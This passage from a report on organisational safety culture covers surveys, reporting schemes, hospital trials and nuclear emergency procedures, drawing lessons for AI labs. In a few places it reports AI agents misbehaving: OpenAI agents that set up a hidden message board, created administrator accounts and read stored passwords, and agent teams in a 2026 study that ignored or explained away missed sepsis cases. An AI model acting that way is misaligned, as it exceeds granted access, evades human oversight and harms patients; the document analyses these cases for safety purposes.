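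It is also unclear how far a good climate prevents injuries. Many studies compared survey answers with injuries that had already happened, and those injuries may have affected the answers, since staff who see a colleague get hurt may conclude that managers do not care about safety. Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted a group's climate better than its climate predicted injuries. Climate was the better predictor in Clarke's figures, but these mix individuals' opinions with group averages. Both effects are plausible, and Payne et al. (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, argue that climate in chemical plants should both predict incidents and reflect earlier ones.

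Morrow and colleagues describe mixed results from studies that followed the same workplaces over time. In one factory, groups with a better safety climate had fewer minor injuries over the next five months. In a five-year study, safe behaviour predicted the following year's accidents, but climate did not. Beus and colleagues found that climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. A score may therefore go out of date quickly, which is a problem for labs that survey staff once a year but change models more often.

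Two other findings from their meta-analysis help with choosing survey questions. Staff's view of management's commitment to safety was the best predictor of injuries. Surveys that also asked how dangerous the job was had inflated correlations with injuries, because dangerous work such as oil drilling causes injuries however well it is managed.

A 2009 US government audit suggested that as many as two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. If workers hide the most injuries where the safety climate is worst, the published correlations understate the link between safety climate and injuries.

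### Scores and performance at US nuclear plants

Injury records are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, as BP learned at Texas City. Morrow and colleagues instead compared each plant's survey score with 11 measures of its performance, including emergency shutdowns, inspectors' findings, operating errors and staff complaints to the regulator. They used figures from the year of the survey and the year after.

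The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, always in the expected direction. Only three measures had significant correlations in both years: unplanned emergency shutdowns, findings about how well the plant identified and fixed problems, and chemical impurities in its systems. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, accounting for about 7% to 20% of the variation. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 22 tests, so the pattern is probably real, although some of the measures overlap.

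The overall score had no significant link with staff injuries in either year. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that surveys can reveal weaknesses in how a plant runs that its injury rate would not show.

The study's larger figures need more caution. All nine parts of the survey together explained up to 52% of the variation in a measure, but nine variables will fit some of the random differences between 63 plants. After the standard adjustment for this, the highest figure for 2010 falls to 43%. For 2011, the adjusted figure is 39% for complaints to the regulator and no more than 15% for any other measure.

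The link with complaints was also the most consistent. Plants where staff saw less of a questioning attitude had more complaints in both years. Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees go to the regulator when they lose confidence in their employer's process. If so, a lab should worry when outside complaints rise while internal reports fall.

One survey cannot establish cause, and all three researchers worked for either the regulator or INPO, which owned the data. The study found that climate scores are related to everyday warning signs, but it could not test whether they predict a catastrophe because no US reactor had a meltdown in those two years.

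### Favourable scores before accidents

A 2003 safety culture survey of staff on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, gave favourable results. On 28 November 2004, a crew was pulling tubing out of a damaged well when the suction drew gas up behind it. The gas escaped through the seabed, and the sea under the platform appeared to boil. Lindberg reports in *Blowout on Snorre A* that helicopters evacuated all but 35 of the 216 people on board. Those who stayed worked through the night and stopped the flow the next morning, when their tanks of heavy drilling mud were almost empty.

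The Norwegian safety regulator concluded that only "chance and favourable circumstances" had prevented the Snorre A blowout from becoming a major accident. It found 28 breaches of the rules, the earliest from more than a year before. The operator, Statoil (now Equinor), reached a similar view in *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), which acknowledges weaknesses in the company's organisation, management, systems and work processes.

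Antonsen compared the survey with the two investigations in *Assessing safety culture*. According to Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker's *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (2022), he concluded that the survey had little predictive value and that its results for the platform were nearly the opposite of the investigators' findings.

Part of the mismatch may be because the survey covered the platform, but 21 of the 28 breaches happened on land, while engineers were planning the work. The platform's crew could have described their own habits honestly and still missed the main danger. An AI lab could repeat this mistake by surveying the researchers who run a test but not the team that configures its network. The organisation may also have changed after the survey, since Statoil took over Snorre only in 2003, as its third operator in little more than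 three years.

Hindsight could also explain some of the difference, but the weaknesses the investigators found persisted. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Statoil Troll Songa Endurance investigation of well control incident* reports largely the same breaches in a later incident and in one at Gullfaks C in 2010, despite extensive work by Statoil in between. Although the regulator may have been looking for the same problems each time, it did find them in each investigation.

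Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues were also able to compare survey answers with an accident, in the Dutch air force. In September 2013, 31 of the 76 members of a helicopter squadron completed a survey with 28 questions. Each question offered five descriptions of behaviour, ranging from immature to mature and listed in random order, and respondents picked the one closest to their own workplace. Most of the answers described a mature culture. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters struck a light post with its rotor while taxiing. The co-pilot had noticed the post but decided not to mention it, even though the squadron had scored highly for openness in the survey.

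One accident is too little evidence for the claim in the paper's title that such surveys "inversely predict" safety. To test it, researchers would need to compare many squadrons with high and low scores, including those that had no accident. The inquiry also covered one crew on one afternoon, while the survey covered the habits of a whole squadron.

When asked what happens after a safety report, 39% of survey respondents chose the description in which nothing changes, making it the most common answer. An average over 28 questions would hide this warning, but a commander who read the answers one by one might have asked what had happened to earlier reports. The accident investigators noted that another of the force's helicopters had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier.

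### How aviation protects people who report

An organisation can learn about particular events from reports if people are willing to file them. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is the best-known attempt to turn a just culture, which protects honest mistakes but not reckless acts, into precise rules. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning everyone else.

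Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove identifying information, return the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and add the anonymous account to a public database.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have the power to punish, may not use the report against her. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or licence suspension on four conditions:

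- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence or qualifications;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she can prove that she filed within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

Accidents and crimes fall outside the scheme altogether, and NASA passes such reports to the authorities with the name attached.

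The ten-day limit gives a pilot a reason to report before she knows whether anyone noticed. Keeping the recipient separate from the regulator also matters. A lab would find this hard to copy internally, because whoever receives an engineer's report may also influence her promotion. The lab could pay an outside body to receive and anonymise reports, in addition to whatever incident reports and whistleblower protections the law requires. On a team of five, though, the details of a test run may identify the author even with her name removed.

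When deviance becomes normal, people take shortcuts deliberately because everyone around them does. A rule that protects only inadvertent violations can discourage them from reporting these shortcuts. An engineer who has reused an administrator password for months, like the rest of her team, would get no protection under the aviation rule and would probably keep quiet. A lab might do better to protect the first person who reports a widespread shortcut and punish only people who continue after the lab has told everyone to stop.

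### Why better teams can record more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. She expected nurses in well-run teams to make fewer mistakes. Nurses and doctors working on a larger study identified errors over six months by reviewing patients' charts and asking staff, while Edmondson surveyed the teams about their leadership and working relationships. Her 1996 article, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, reports that the units with better leadership and relationships had higher rates of detected errors. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest.

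Edmondson suspected that the better teams were more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results observed and interviewed staff, then ranked the units by openness. The ranking closely matched the rates of detected errors. In the more open units, nurses described mistakes as normal and worth discussing, while in others they expected blame.

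The result is suggestive at best, because the study covered only eight units. Edmondson also had no independent count of actual errors, so she could not rule out that the open units treated sicker patients and really did make more mistakes. But her explanation fits the ranking, and whatever happened in those units, error reports depend on staff's willingness to report as well as on the number of errors. If one team has 100 near misses and reports 80% of them, it records 80. If another has 200 and reports 20%, it records 40, so it appears twice as safe despite having twice as many near misses.

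A falling count of error reports can mean that a lab has become safer or that its staff have stopped reporting. The lab needs independent evidence of how many events occurred to tell which.

Comparing two sources can give an estimate of the total number of events, including those that neither source recorded. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose staff report 40 unexplained network connections in a quarter, automatic monitoring flags 50, and 20 appear in both. The monitor caught half of the events that staff reported. If it also caught half of all events, there were about 100, of which both sources missed 30. The method assumes that the two sources are independent. In practice both tend to catch the obvious events, so the true number is probably higher.

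### What an AI lab could measure

A lab could track at least three things without waiting for an accident, though people could distort each of them.

| Measure | How people could game it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses reported per 1,000 test runs | Managers discourage reports to make the number fall, or staff file trivial ones to make it rise | Search the logs of randomly chosen runs for events that nobody reported |
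| Time from first sighting to escalation | Staff start the clock when they open a ticket, or never record a slow case | Reconstruct the first sighting from messages and logs for a sample of cases |
| Share of safety objections answered in writing | Managers send stock replies, or deal with awkward objections only in conversation | Ask the objectors, anonymously, whether the reply dealt with their point |

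Time to escalation would have been the most revealing measure at OpenAI, where news of the agents' message board had still not reached the leaders responsible for incidents after about 40 days. An average of completed escalations would have left this case out, so a lab should also list the warnings still waiting for a decision and how long each has waited. The list will still miss sightings that nobody writes down, so someone also has to check the logs.

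The third measure, the share of objections that get a written answer, depends on what a lab counts as an objection. If it counted only formal dissent, it would miss warnings like the one Rockwell gave NASA before *Challenger*'s last flight. It could instead count every time a specialist says they cannot vouch for a test or release. Written answers can still be poor, so someone outside the project should read a sample.

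All three measures become less trustworthy once anyone's bonus depends on them, just as injury counts do when workers hide injuries to keep a reward. The National Academies committee endorsed the view that survey numbers are "the least important aspect" of assessing a culture. They are mainly useful for starting conversations between managers and staff about the reasons for the answers. If reports from one team suddenly stop, for example, its manager should find out why before assuming that safety has improved.

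## Trials of programmes meant to change safety culture

Surveys and error counts can reveal a weak safety culture, but finding out whether managers can strengthen it, and whether fewer people are harmed as a result, requires a trial. Most such trials took place in hospitals, which have many similar units to compare and enough deaths and infections for a change to be measurable.

### Crew resource management

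In December 1978 a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, preoccupied with a landing gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The first officer and the flight engineer had both mentioned the fuel, but neither insisted. Airlines responded to accidents like this with crew resource management, which trains junior crew members to challenge a captain and captains to welcome such challenges. In a lab, the captain's counterpart might be a research lead who badly wants a run to finish.

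In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published evaluations of crew resource management training. They found that trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and behaved differently afterwards, but they could not establish whether flying had become safer. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour. There is still no direct evidence that the training prevents crashes. Such evidence is hard to get because crashes are very rare, and airlines introduced the courses over decades when aircraft and warning systems were also improving.

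Evaluations of similar training in hospitals, such as the widely used American programme *TeamSTEPPS*, often measure only attitudes. *A human factors intervention in a hospital* describes a study that surveyed staff on one Norwegian surgical ward before the training and again after 6 and 12 months. The researchers chose the ward for convenience and because its leaders were willing. In another project, summarised in *Enhancing Teamwork and Patient Safety Through TeamSTEPPS®*, participants reported more confidence and an intention to use what they had learned. Self-reports like these may be biased, because people who have just taken a course on speaking up know which answers the course leaders hope for.

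Watching staff at work is more reliable but takes a lot of time. In *The effect of teamwork training on team performance and clinical outcome*, a British study of aviation-style training, Morgan, Hadi and colleagues (2015) had two trained observers sit through 72 complete operations. Even in a hospital where 17 of every 1,000 surgical patients die, only about one death would be expected in 72 operations, so a study of this size can detect a change in behaviour but almost certainly not a change in deaths.

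### Team training in US veterans' hospitals

The US Veterans Health Administration adapted crew resource management for its operating theatres. It closed each hospital's theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another about safety risks and to use a checklist for briefings before each operation and debriefings afterwards. Coaches interviewed each team by telephone four times over the next year.

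*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that were still waiting for it, using a sample of 182,409 operations. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in a year at the trained hospitals and by 7% at the others. Each additional quarter in the programme was associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. Staff described learning in briefings that a patient was taking blood thinners or needed clearance from a heart specialist before surgery. An AI lab could hold a similar briefing before a risky test and ask, for example, which services the agents can reach.

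The main weakness is that the order in which hospitals trained was not random. Regional directors ranked the available dates by how ready their hospitals were. The trained hospitals also started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15, and both groups ended at 14. Hospitals tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway (regression to the mean). When Neily and colleagues matched hospitals with similar starting points, the decline was still about 50% greater in the trained group. The unmatched comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because, judging by the published margins of error, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between declines of 18% and 7% about one time in seven.

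A later trial did assign the training at random. According to *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, deaths fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The reviewers attribute this result to flawed methods, including that staff and assessors knew who had received the training. But such knowledge usually makes a programme look better than it is, so the trial's wide margin of error, which included both a large benefit and a large harm, is a better explanation. The review also covers a programme after which deaths fell from 2.7% to 1% within nine months but rose again to 1.5% a year later, so staff may need to repeat training even where it works.

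### Infections in Michigan and England

A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein near the heart, and it can carry bacteria into the blood. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) asked 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, to follow five established practices, such as washing hands and removing lines patients no longer need. The units also received a checklist, a cart with all the supplies, regular figures on their infections and a programme to improve their safety culture. Except in emergencies, staff stopped any colleague who skipped a step.

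The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months (a catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day). The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. But the study had no control group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no data from before the programme. The fall was at least as large in the 53 units with complete records, so the missing data probably do not explain it.

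How much of the improvement came from culture is less clear. When the project began, 19% of the hospitals included the recommended skin disinfectant in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the organisers wrote to the chief executives, 64% stocked it in their central-line carts. Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts of the programme separately, so better supplies may have mattered as much as better teamwork.

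England copied the programme in more than 200 intensive care units between 2009 and 2011 and called it Matching Michigan. The infection rate in adult units fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, although units varied widely in how they detected and reported infections. The rate ended at 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as in Michigan.

The English units joined in four successive groups, so units in the programme could be compared with units still waiting. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that infections fell just as fast in the waiting units. Each new group started at about the infection rate the previous group had already reached. Infections caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same speed. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made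 the whole 60% fall look like an effect of the programme.

The Michigan programme may still have worked despite this result. In a randomised trial in other American hospitals, those using the programme improved faster than the general trend. English units also had less room to improve, because they started with 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days and most of the recommended practices had been government policy since 2007.

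### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Everyone present also gives their name and role. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. The trial followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

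This study also lacked a control group, and staff may have taken more care because they knew that researchers were counting complications. At one hospital, 94% of patients received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Either the checklist helped in ways that the six steps do not capture, such as better communication, or something else changed at the same time.

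In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after the checklist was introduced at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, so the checklist may have helped a little, but they rule out the halving that Haynes and colleagues saw. In an article published by Longwoods, clinicians who had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's methods and worried that patients would suffer because of the study.

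Part of the difference is that Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since 61% had operations that did not require a hospital stay. Even in the first study, deaths in the four hospitals in rich countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. But Ontario's complications hardly changed, which raises the question of what staff were doing with the checklist.

### Taking up a practice or ticking the boxes

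Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Such figures may be too high, as the title of The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* suggests. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death fell sharply only for patients whose checklists were fully completed. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because teams are likely to skip steps in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

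Ontario did not require team training, whereas the veterans' hospitals trained whole teams and coached them for a year. The difference is one of degree, because almost all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Several researchers from the original checklist study later drew a similar lesson. *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change*, by Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, describes a voluntary twelve-part programme for hospitals in South Carolina, based on the view that surgical teams have to change their behaviour.

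The best evidence on uptake comes from England, where Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units, 17 of them in the Matching Michigan programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff reported that the programme had transformed one unit, boosted existing efforts in five and changed little in 11. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they were supposed to use the checklist while inserting a line, and staff in only two always did so. Many staff saw the programme as one more government order about a problem they had already solved.

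Staff in the unit that changed most had not known how high their infection rate was, and the figures shocked them. A young consultant assigned a senior nurse to watch each line insertion and interrupt if anything went wrong. The consultants had nurses watch them too, to show junior doctors that the rule applied to everyone. Elsewhere, a junior doctor described inserting lines with only gloves for protection, because that was how the consultant did it and arguing would make the rest of the day miserable.

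These observations cannot prove that senior support caused the improvement, because only one unit was transformed. But they do explain how a hospital can report nearly perfect compliance without much change in its operating theatres. A lab that introduces a pre-run checklist should therefore watch a few teams use it and find out whether anyone has stopped a run because of an answer.

### Hospitals that adopted high-reliability principles

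Some hospitals have tried to apply the five high-reliability principles to all their work. Genesis Health System, the Iowa group whose reforms took about eight years, eventually reported no serious errors. Cincinnati Children's Hospital reported in 2012 that its rate of serious safety events had fallen by about two-thirds after a similar programme.

Both claims rest on before-and-after comparisons, which Matching Michigan shows can be badly misleading. Hospitals often launch a programme after an especially bad year. If a hospital that averages ten serious events a year starts its programme after a year with 15, it should expect about ten the following year, a fall of a third, even if the programme does nothing. Hospitals that see no improvement are also less likely to publish.

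The definition of a serious safety event also leaves room for judgement. Genesis counted only cases in which staff departed from the accepted standard of care and the patient suffered more than minor temporary harm. Someone at the hospital decides whether each case qualifies, and a hospital that has publicly committed to zero such events has a reason to decide that it does not. Deaths from all causes are harder to reclassify, so the veterans' study, which used that measure, is more convincing than a count of serious events.

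The hospitals' efforts may still have been useful. A hospital group could find out at little extra cost whether the programme works by introducing it at its sites in random order and having outsiders review the records without knowing which sites had started.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents now do much of a lab's work, often in teams, so the lab's safety also depends on how its agents respond to danger. In the attack on Hugging Face, none of the agents alerted a human. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that act safely alone also do so in a team.

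In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coders. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five of Anthropic's Claude models.

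The teams generally made worse choices for patients than lone agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the lone agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A lab therefore cannot predict how safely a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

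Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders usually checked only their own part of the program. When they saw that the program missed sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Statistically, whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task it accounted for only 16%, which could have been chance, so something else must explain most of that gap.

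Several obvious remedies did not reliably help. These included having agents review one another's work, in some versions with instructions to look for safety problems, making every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole program, and requiring coders to take safety concerns to the manager. The researchers had more success when they named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and had the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The table gives the gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across the five models.

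| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Only combining a lead with the specification worked fairly consistently, and even that did not fully close the gap in the news task. The two seem to work in different ways. In the sepsis task, teams with a lead tested the whole program more often and fixed more of the problems they found. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested, but it made their decisions more cautious.

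This experiment has a stronger design than most of the hospital studies, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random and could run the same team repeatedly. But all the models came from one developer, which employs two of the four researchers and funded the work through its fellowship programme. Another Claude model assessed the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, with access to each run's outcome. The safety score also rewards simple caution, since a program that treated every patient would score perfectly, at a cost of $4,000 per patient.

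The most important limit for unforeseen events is that the agents knew from the start which harm to avoid. A safety lead who checks for missed sepsis cases might not notice agents leaving messages in a package store. Srinivasan and colleagues also did not test giving the role to a person or a different model, which might notice problems the team misses.

Naming one responsible agent worked better than telling all agents to take responsibility. The English unit that improved most had also given a particular nurse the job of interrupting. The similarity is suggestive, but a language model and a nurse may hold back for different reasons. A lab can at least test the idea on its own agents within days.

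### Why trials cannot reach catastrophes

A trial needs about 50 cases in the group without the programme to have an 80% chance of detecting that the programme halves a type of harm. At their original infection rate, Michigan's intensive care units would have had 50 infections in about 6,500 catheter-days, and together they logged almost 20,000 catheter-days a month. If each AI lab had a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year, the same trial would need about 5,000 years of lab operation without the programme and another 5,000 with it.

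Trials can test habits only against common harms, and some habits are more likely than others to carry over to rare ones. The five practices for preventing central-line infections work because doctors already know the causes. Challenging a senior colleague, or stopping work when something looks wrong, could also help with an event that nobody has foreseen. But most hospital programmes combined these habits with checklists, supplies and feedback, so their results cannot separate the effect of speaking up from the rest.

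A lab with 40 research teams could separate the two by training 20 of them, chosen at random, to challenge decisions and stop runs, and training the other 20 six months later. Reviewers who did not know which teams had been trained would search both groups' logs for near misses and check how many had been reported and how quickly.

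## Emergency procedures and command systems for events nobody planned for

When someone reports danger, the organisation still has to respond, sometimes to an event that none of its procedures describes. Nuclear operators and fire services rebuilt their control frameworks after events they were unprepared for.

### How operators misread Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island 2 reactor in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the command to close had been sent. Pressure was falling, which suggested a leak, but the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that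 controls pressure in the cooling system. The operators had learned never to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not consider operator error the fundamental cause. The operators' training had paid too little attention to serious accidents, and the procedures were so confusing that they could be read as recommending what the operators did. Thirteen months earlier, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, had noticed that operators made the same mistake in a similar accident. He urged the company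 to send out clear instructions, but the company sent none.

The nuclear industry had studied the worst equipment failure it could think of, the break of a huge pipe, and assumed that smaller accidents needed less analysis. Equipment has to respond automatically to a large break because it develops so fast, but the response to a small, slower leak depends on people. At Three Mile Island, the operators faced readings that matched none of the accidents they had trained for. The commission pointed out that combinations of minor failures are also much more likely than a huge break.

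### Procedures that protect functions

Before the accident, emergency procedures were event-based. Operators first identified the type of accident, then followed the procedure for it. If their diagnosis was wrong, they would follow the wrong procedure. The aim of NRC's *Task HF4* was for operators to be able to control an upset "without first having to diagnose the specific initiating event". The resulting symptom-based procedures direct staff to protect a few vital functions, such as cooling, whatever the cause.

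*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985) describes such a system at a plant in Alabama. It lists six functions in a fixed order of priority. The first three are stopping the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and carrying heat away through the steam generators. For each function, operators answer a short series of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings. The answers determine the function's colour: red for in jeopardy, orange for a severe challenge, yellow for "not satisfied" and green for satisfied.

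Suppose that pressure is falling, the pressuriser is filling and nobody knows why. The two styles lead an operator through the next step differently:

- **Event-based:** Is the reactor losing coolant? The operator compares her readings with a list of signs. Falling pressure fits, but a rising water level does not. She decides there is no leak and turns to another procedure, under which she may reduce the cooling water.
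- **Symptom-based:** Are the thermometers at the top of the core below 1,200°F (649°C)? If at least five read higher, the status is red. She stops what she is doing and starts the procedure for restoring core cooling, whether the cause is a stuck valve, a broken pipe or something else.

If the core is cooler than that, she checks whether the water is at least 23°F (13°C) below its boiling point. If it isn't, she should keep the emergency water flowing. At Three Mile Island the water began to boil within minutes, so an operator making this check would have known to keep the emergency water flowing long before the core was damaged.

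The system also sets the order in which operators address problems. A red status for core cooling outranks a red status for the containment building, which outranks any orange status. Operators must drop their current procedure only for a red or orange status, and can decide for themselves when the status is yellow. The designers required five high readings because a single broken thermometer could otherwise raise a false alarm.

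Operators at Farley still began by diagnosing the accident and following the procedure written for it, which can be more precise, and they checked the six functions at the same time. The function checks were a last line of defence for combinations of failures that the other procedures did not cover. Procedures for boiling-water reactors are similar. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they are based on what the instruments show and are not limited to postulated accidents, so they also cover sequences with a very small calculated probability.

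Symptom-based procedures also have weaknesses. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a report from the years after the accident, warned that different accidents can have similar symptoms, which may leave operators unsure what to do. Restoring one function can also endanger another. For example, operators may cool an overheating core by rapidly lowering the pressure in the steam generators, but the sudden cooling can stress the reactor vessel.

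Nobody has measured how many meltdowns symptom-based procedures have prevented. NRC's *Task I.C* assumed that better procedures of all kinds would cut human error by 30%, which lowered the estimated frequency of core melt in one common reactor type from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 reactor-years. The estimate shows how much human error contributes to the calculated risk, but the size of the drop depends almost entirely on the assumed 30%. The case for symptom-based procedures rests mainly on the reasoning behind them and on simulator tests of crews.

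### Improvising at two Fukushima plants

A procedure that starts from instrument readings is of little use when the instruments stop working, as they did at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a tsunami about 13 metres high then flooded its generators. The plant's original designers had expected waves of about 3 metres. In 2008 trial calculations by its owner, TEPCO, had shown that water could reach 13.7 to 15.7 metres, but the company had not acted on them.

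The same earthquake and tsunami hit TEPCO's Fukushima Daini plant, 12 kilometres to the south, but the plant avoided a meltdown. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a study for the US Congress by the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, describes what happened at both plants.

| | Daiichi, Units 1–3 | Daini, Units 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami height | About 13 m | About 9 m |
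| Height of main site | 10 m | 12 m |
| Outside power | None until 18 March | One line survived |
| Batteries | Flooded at Units 1 and 2; later ran down at Unit 3 | Survived |
| Instruments | Mostly dark, or unreliable | Working |
| Improvisation | Car batteries and fire engines | New pump motors and nearly 9 km of temporary cable |
| Outcome | Three meltdowns | All four reactors safely cold by 15 March |

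Staff at both plants improvised, but those at Daini could monitor their reactors and still had some working cooling systems, which gave them about a day and a half to lay cables and replace motors. Staff at Daiichi had to work out what was happening while trying to fix it. The comparison cannot show that Daini's staff were better at improvising, because they had less damage to deal with. The National Research Council judged that Daini's outcome could have been far worse if the plant had lost its last power line.

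Communication also mattered. At 02:45 on 13 March, the operators of Daiichi's Unit 3 switched off a cooling system they feared would leak. They planned to inject water with a weaker pump, but could not open the valves needed to lower the reactor's pressure. They had told colleagues in the emergency centre about the plan, but the plant's superintendent did not learn what had happened until 03:55. According to the National Academies account, the centre was so noisy that someone misheard the word for "manually" as "automatically", and an automatic stop would not have been alarming.

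Staff then spent almost two hours taking batteries from their own cars and another hour connecting them. Water finally entered the reactor at 09:25, after more than six hours without cooling, although core damage could begin in less than two. A Japanese investigation committee found that the emergency centre was not organised to support tasks missing from the accident procedures, which delayed the use of fire engines. The operators' plan might have failed anyway, because the pump was probably too weak for the rising pressure. Someone might have noticed this if the operators had checked the plan with the centre before switching off the cooling.

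### Spare equipment kept apart from the plant

INPO (2012) concluded that nuclear plants must also prepare for the unexpected, including events more severe than they were designed to withstand. The US industry responded with FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". Plants keep portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables in protected places away from the reactor. Two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold more sets that can reach any US plant within about a day.

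FLEX planners assume that an extreme event, whatever its cause, has disabled the plant's normal power, and they provide another way to cool the fuel. Storing the backup equipment away from the main system reduces the chance that a single flood or fire destroys both.

Even so, the first plans left gaps. The National Research Council noted in 2014 that one Pennsylvania plant's strategy assumed its batteries would survive, although operators with no power at all have only a few hours to prevent core damage. Staff must also lower the reactor's pressure before they can use portable pumps, and if the core is already damaged, radiation may keep them away from the hose connections. The council therefore recommended better protection for batteries, and software on independent laptops that could estimate the reactor's condition when the instruments fail. It also stressed that staff must understand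 how the plant works in order to improvise, because they will have no instructions to follow.

A lab could prepare in the same way at modest cost. It would need a way to stop jobs and cut network connections without using the cluster's own administrator accounts, a separate channel for staff to talk on, and copies of its logs stored elsewhere. OpenAI's agents had created administrator accounts and read stored passwords, so responders could not assume that only they had access to their usual tools.

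### How incident command works

Even with good equipment, people need to know who is in charge. In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. Fire agencies that came to help one another used different terms, radio frequencies and chains of command. Over the next decade they developed the Incident Command System, which is now standard for American emergency services.

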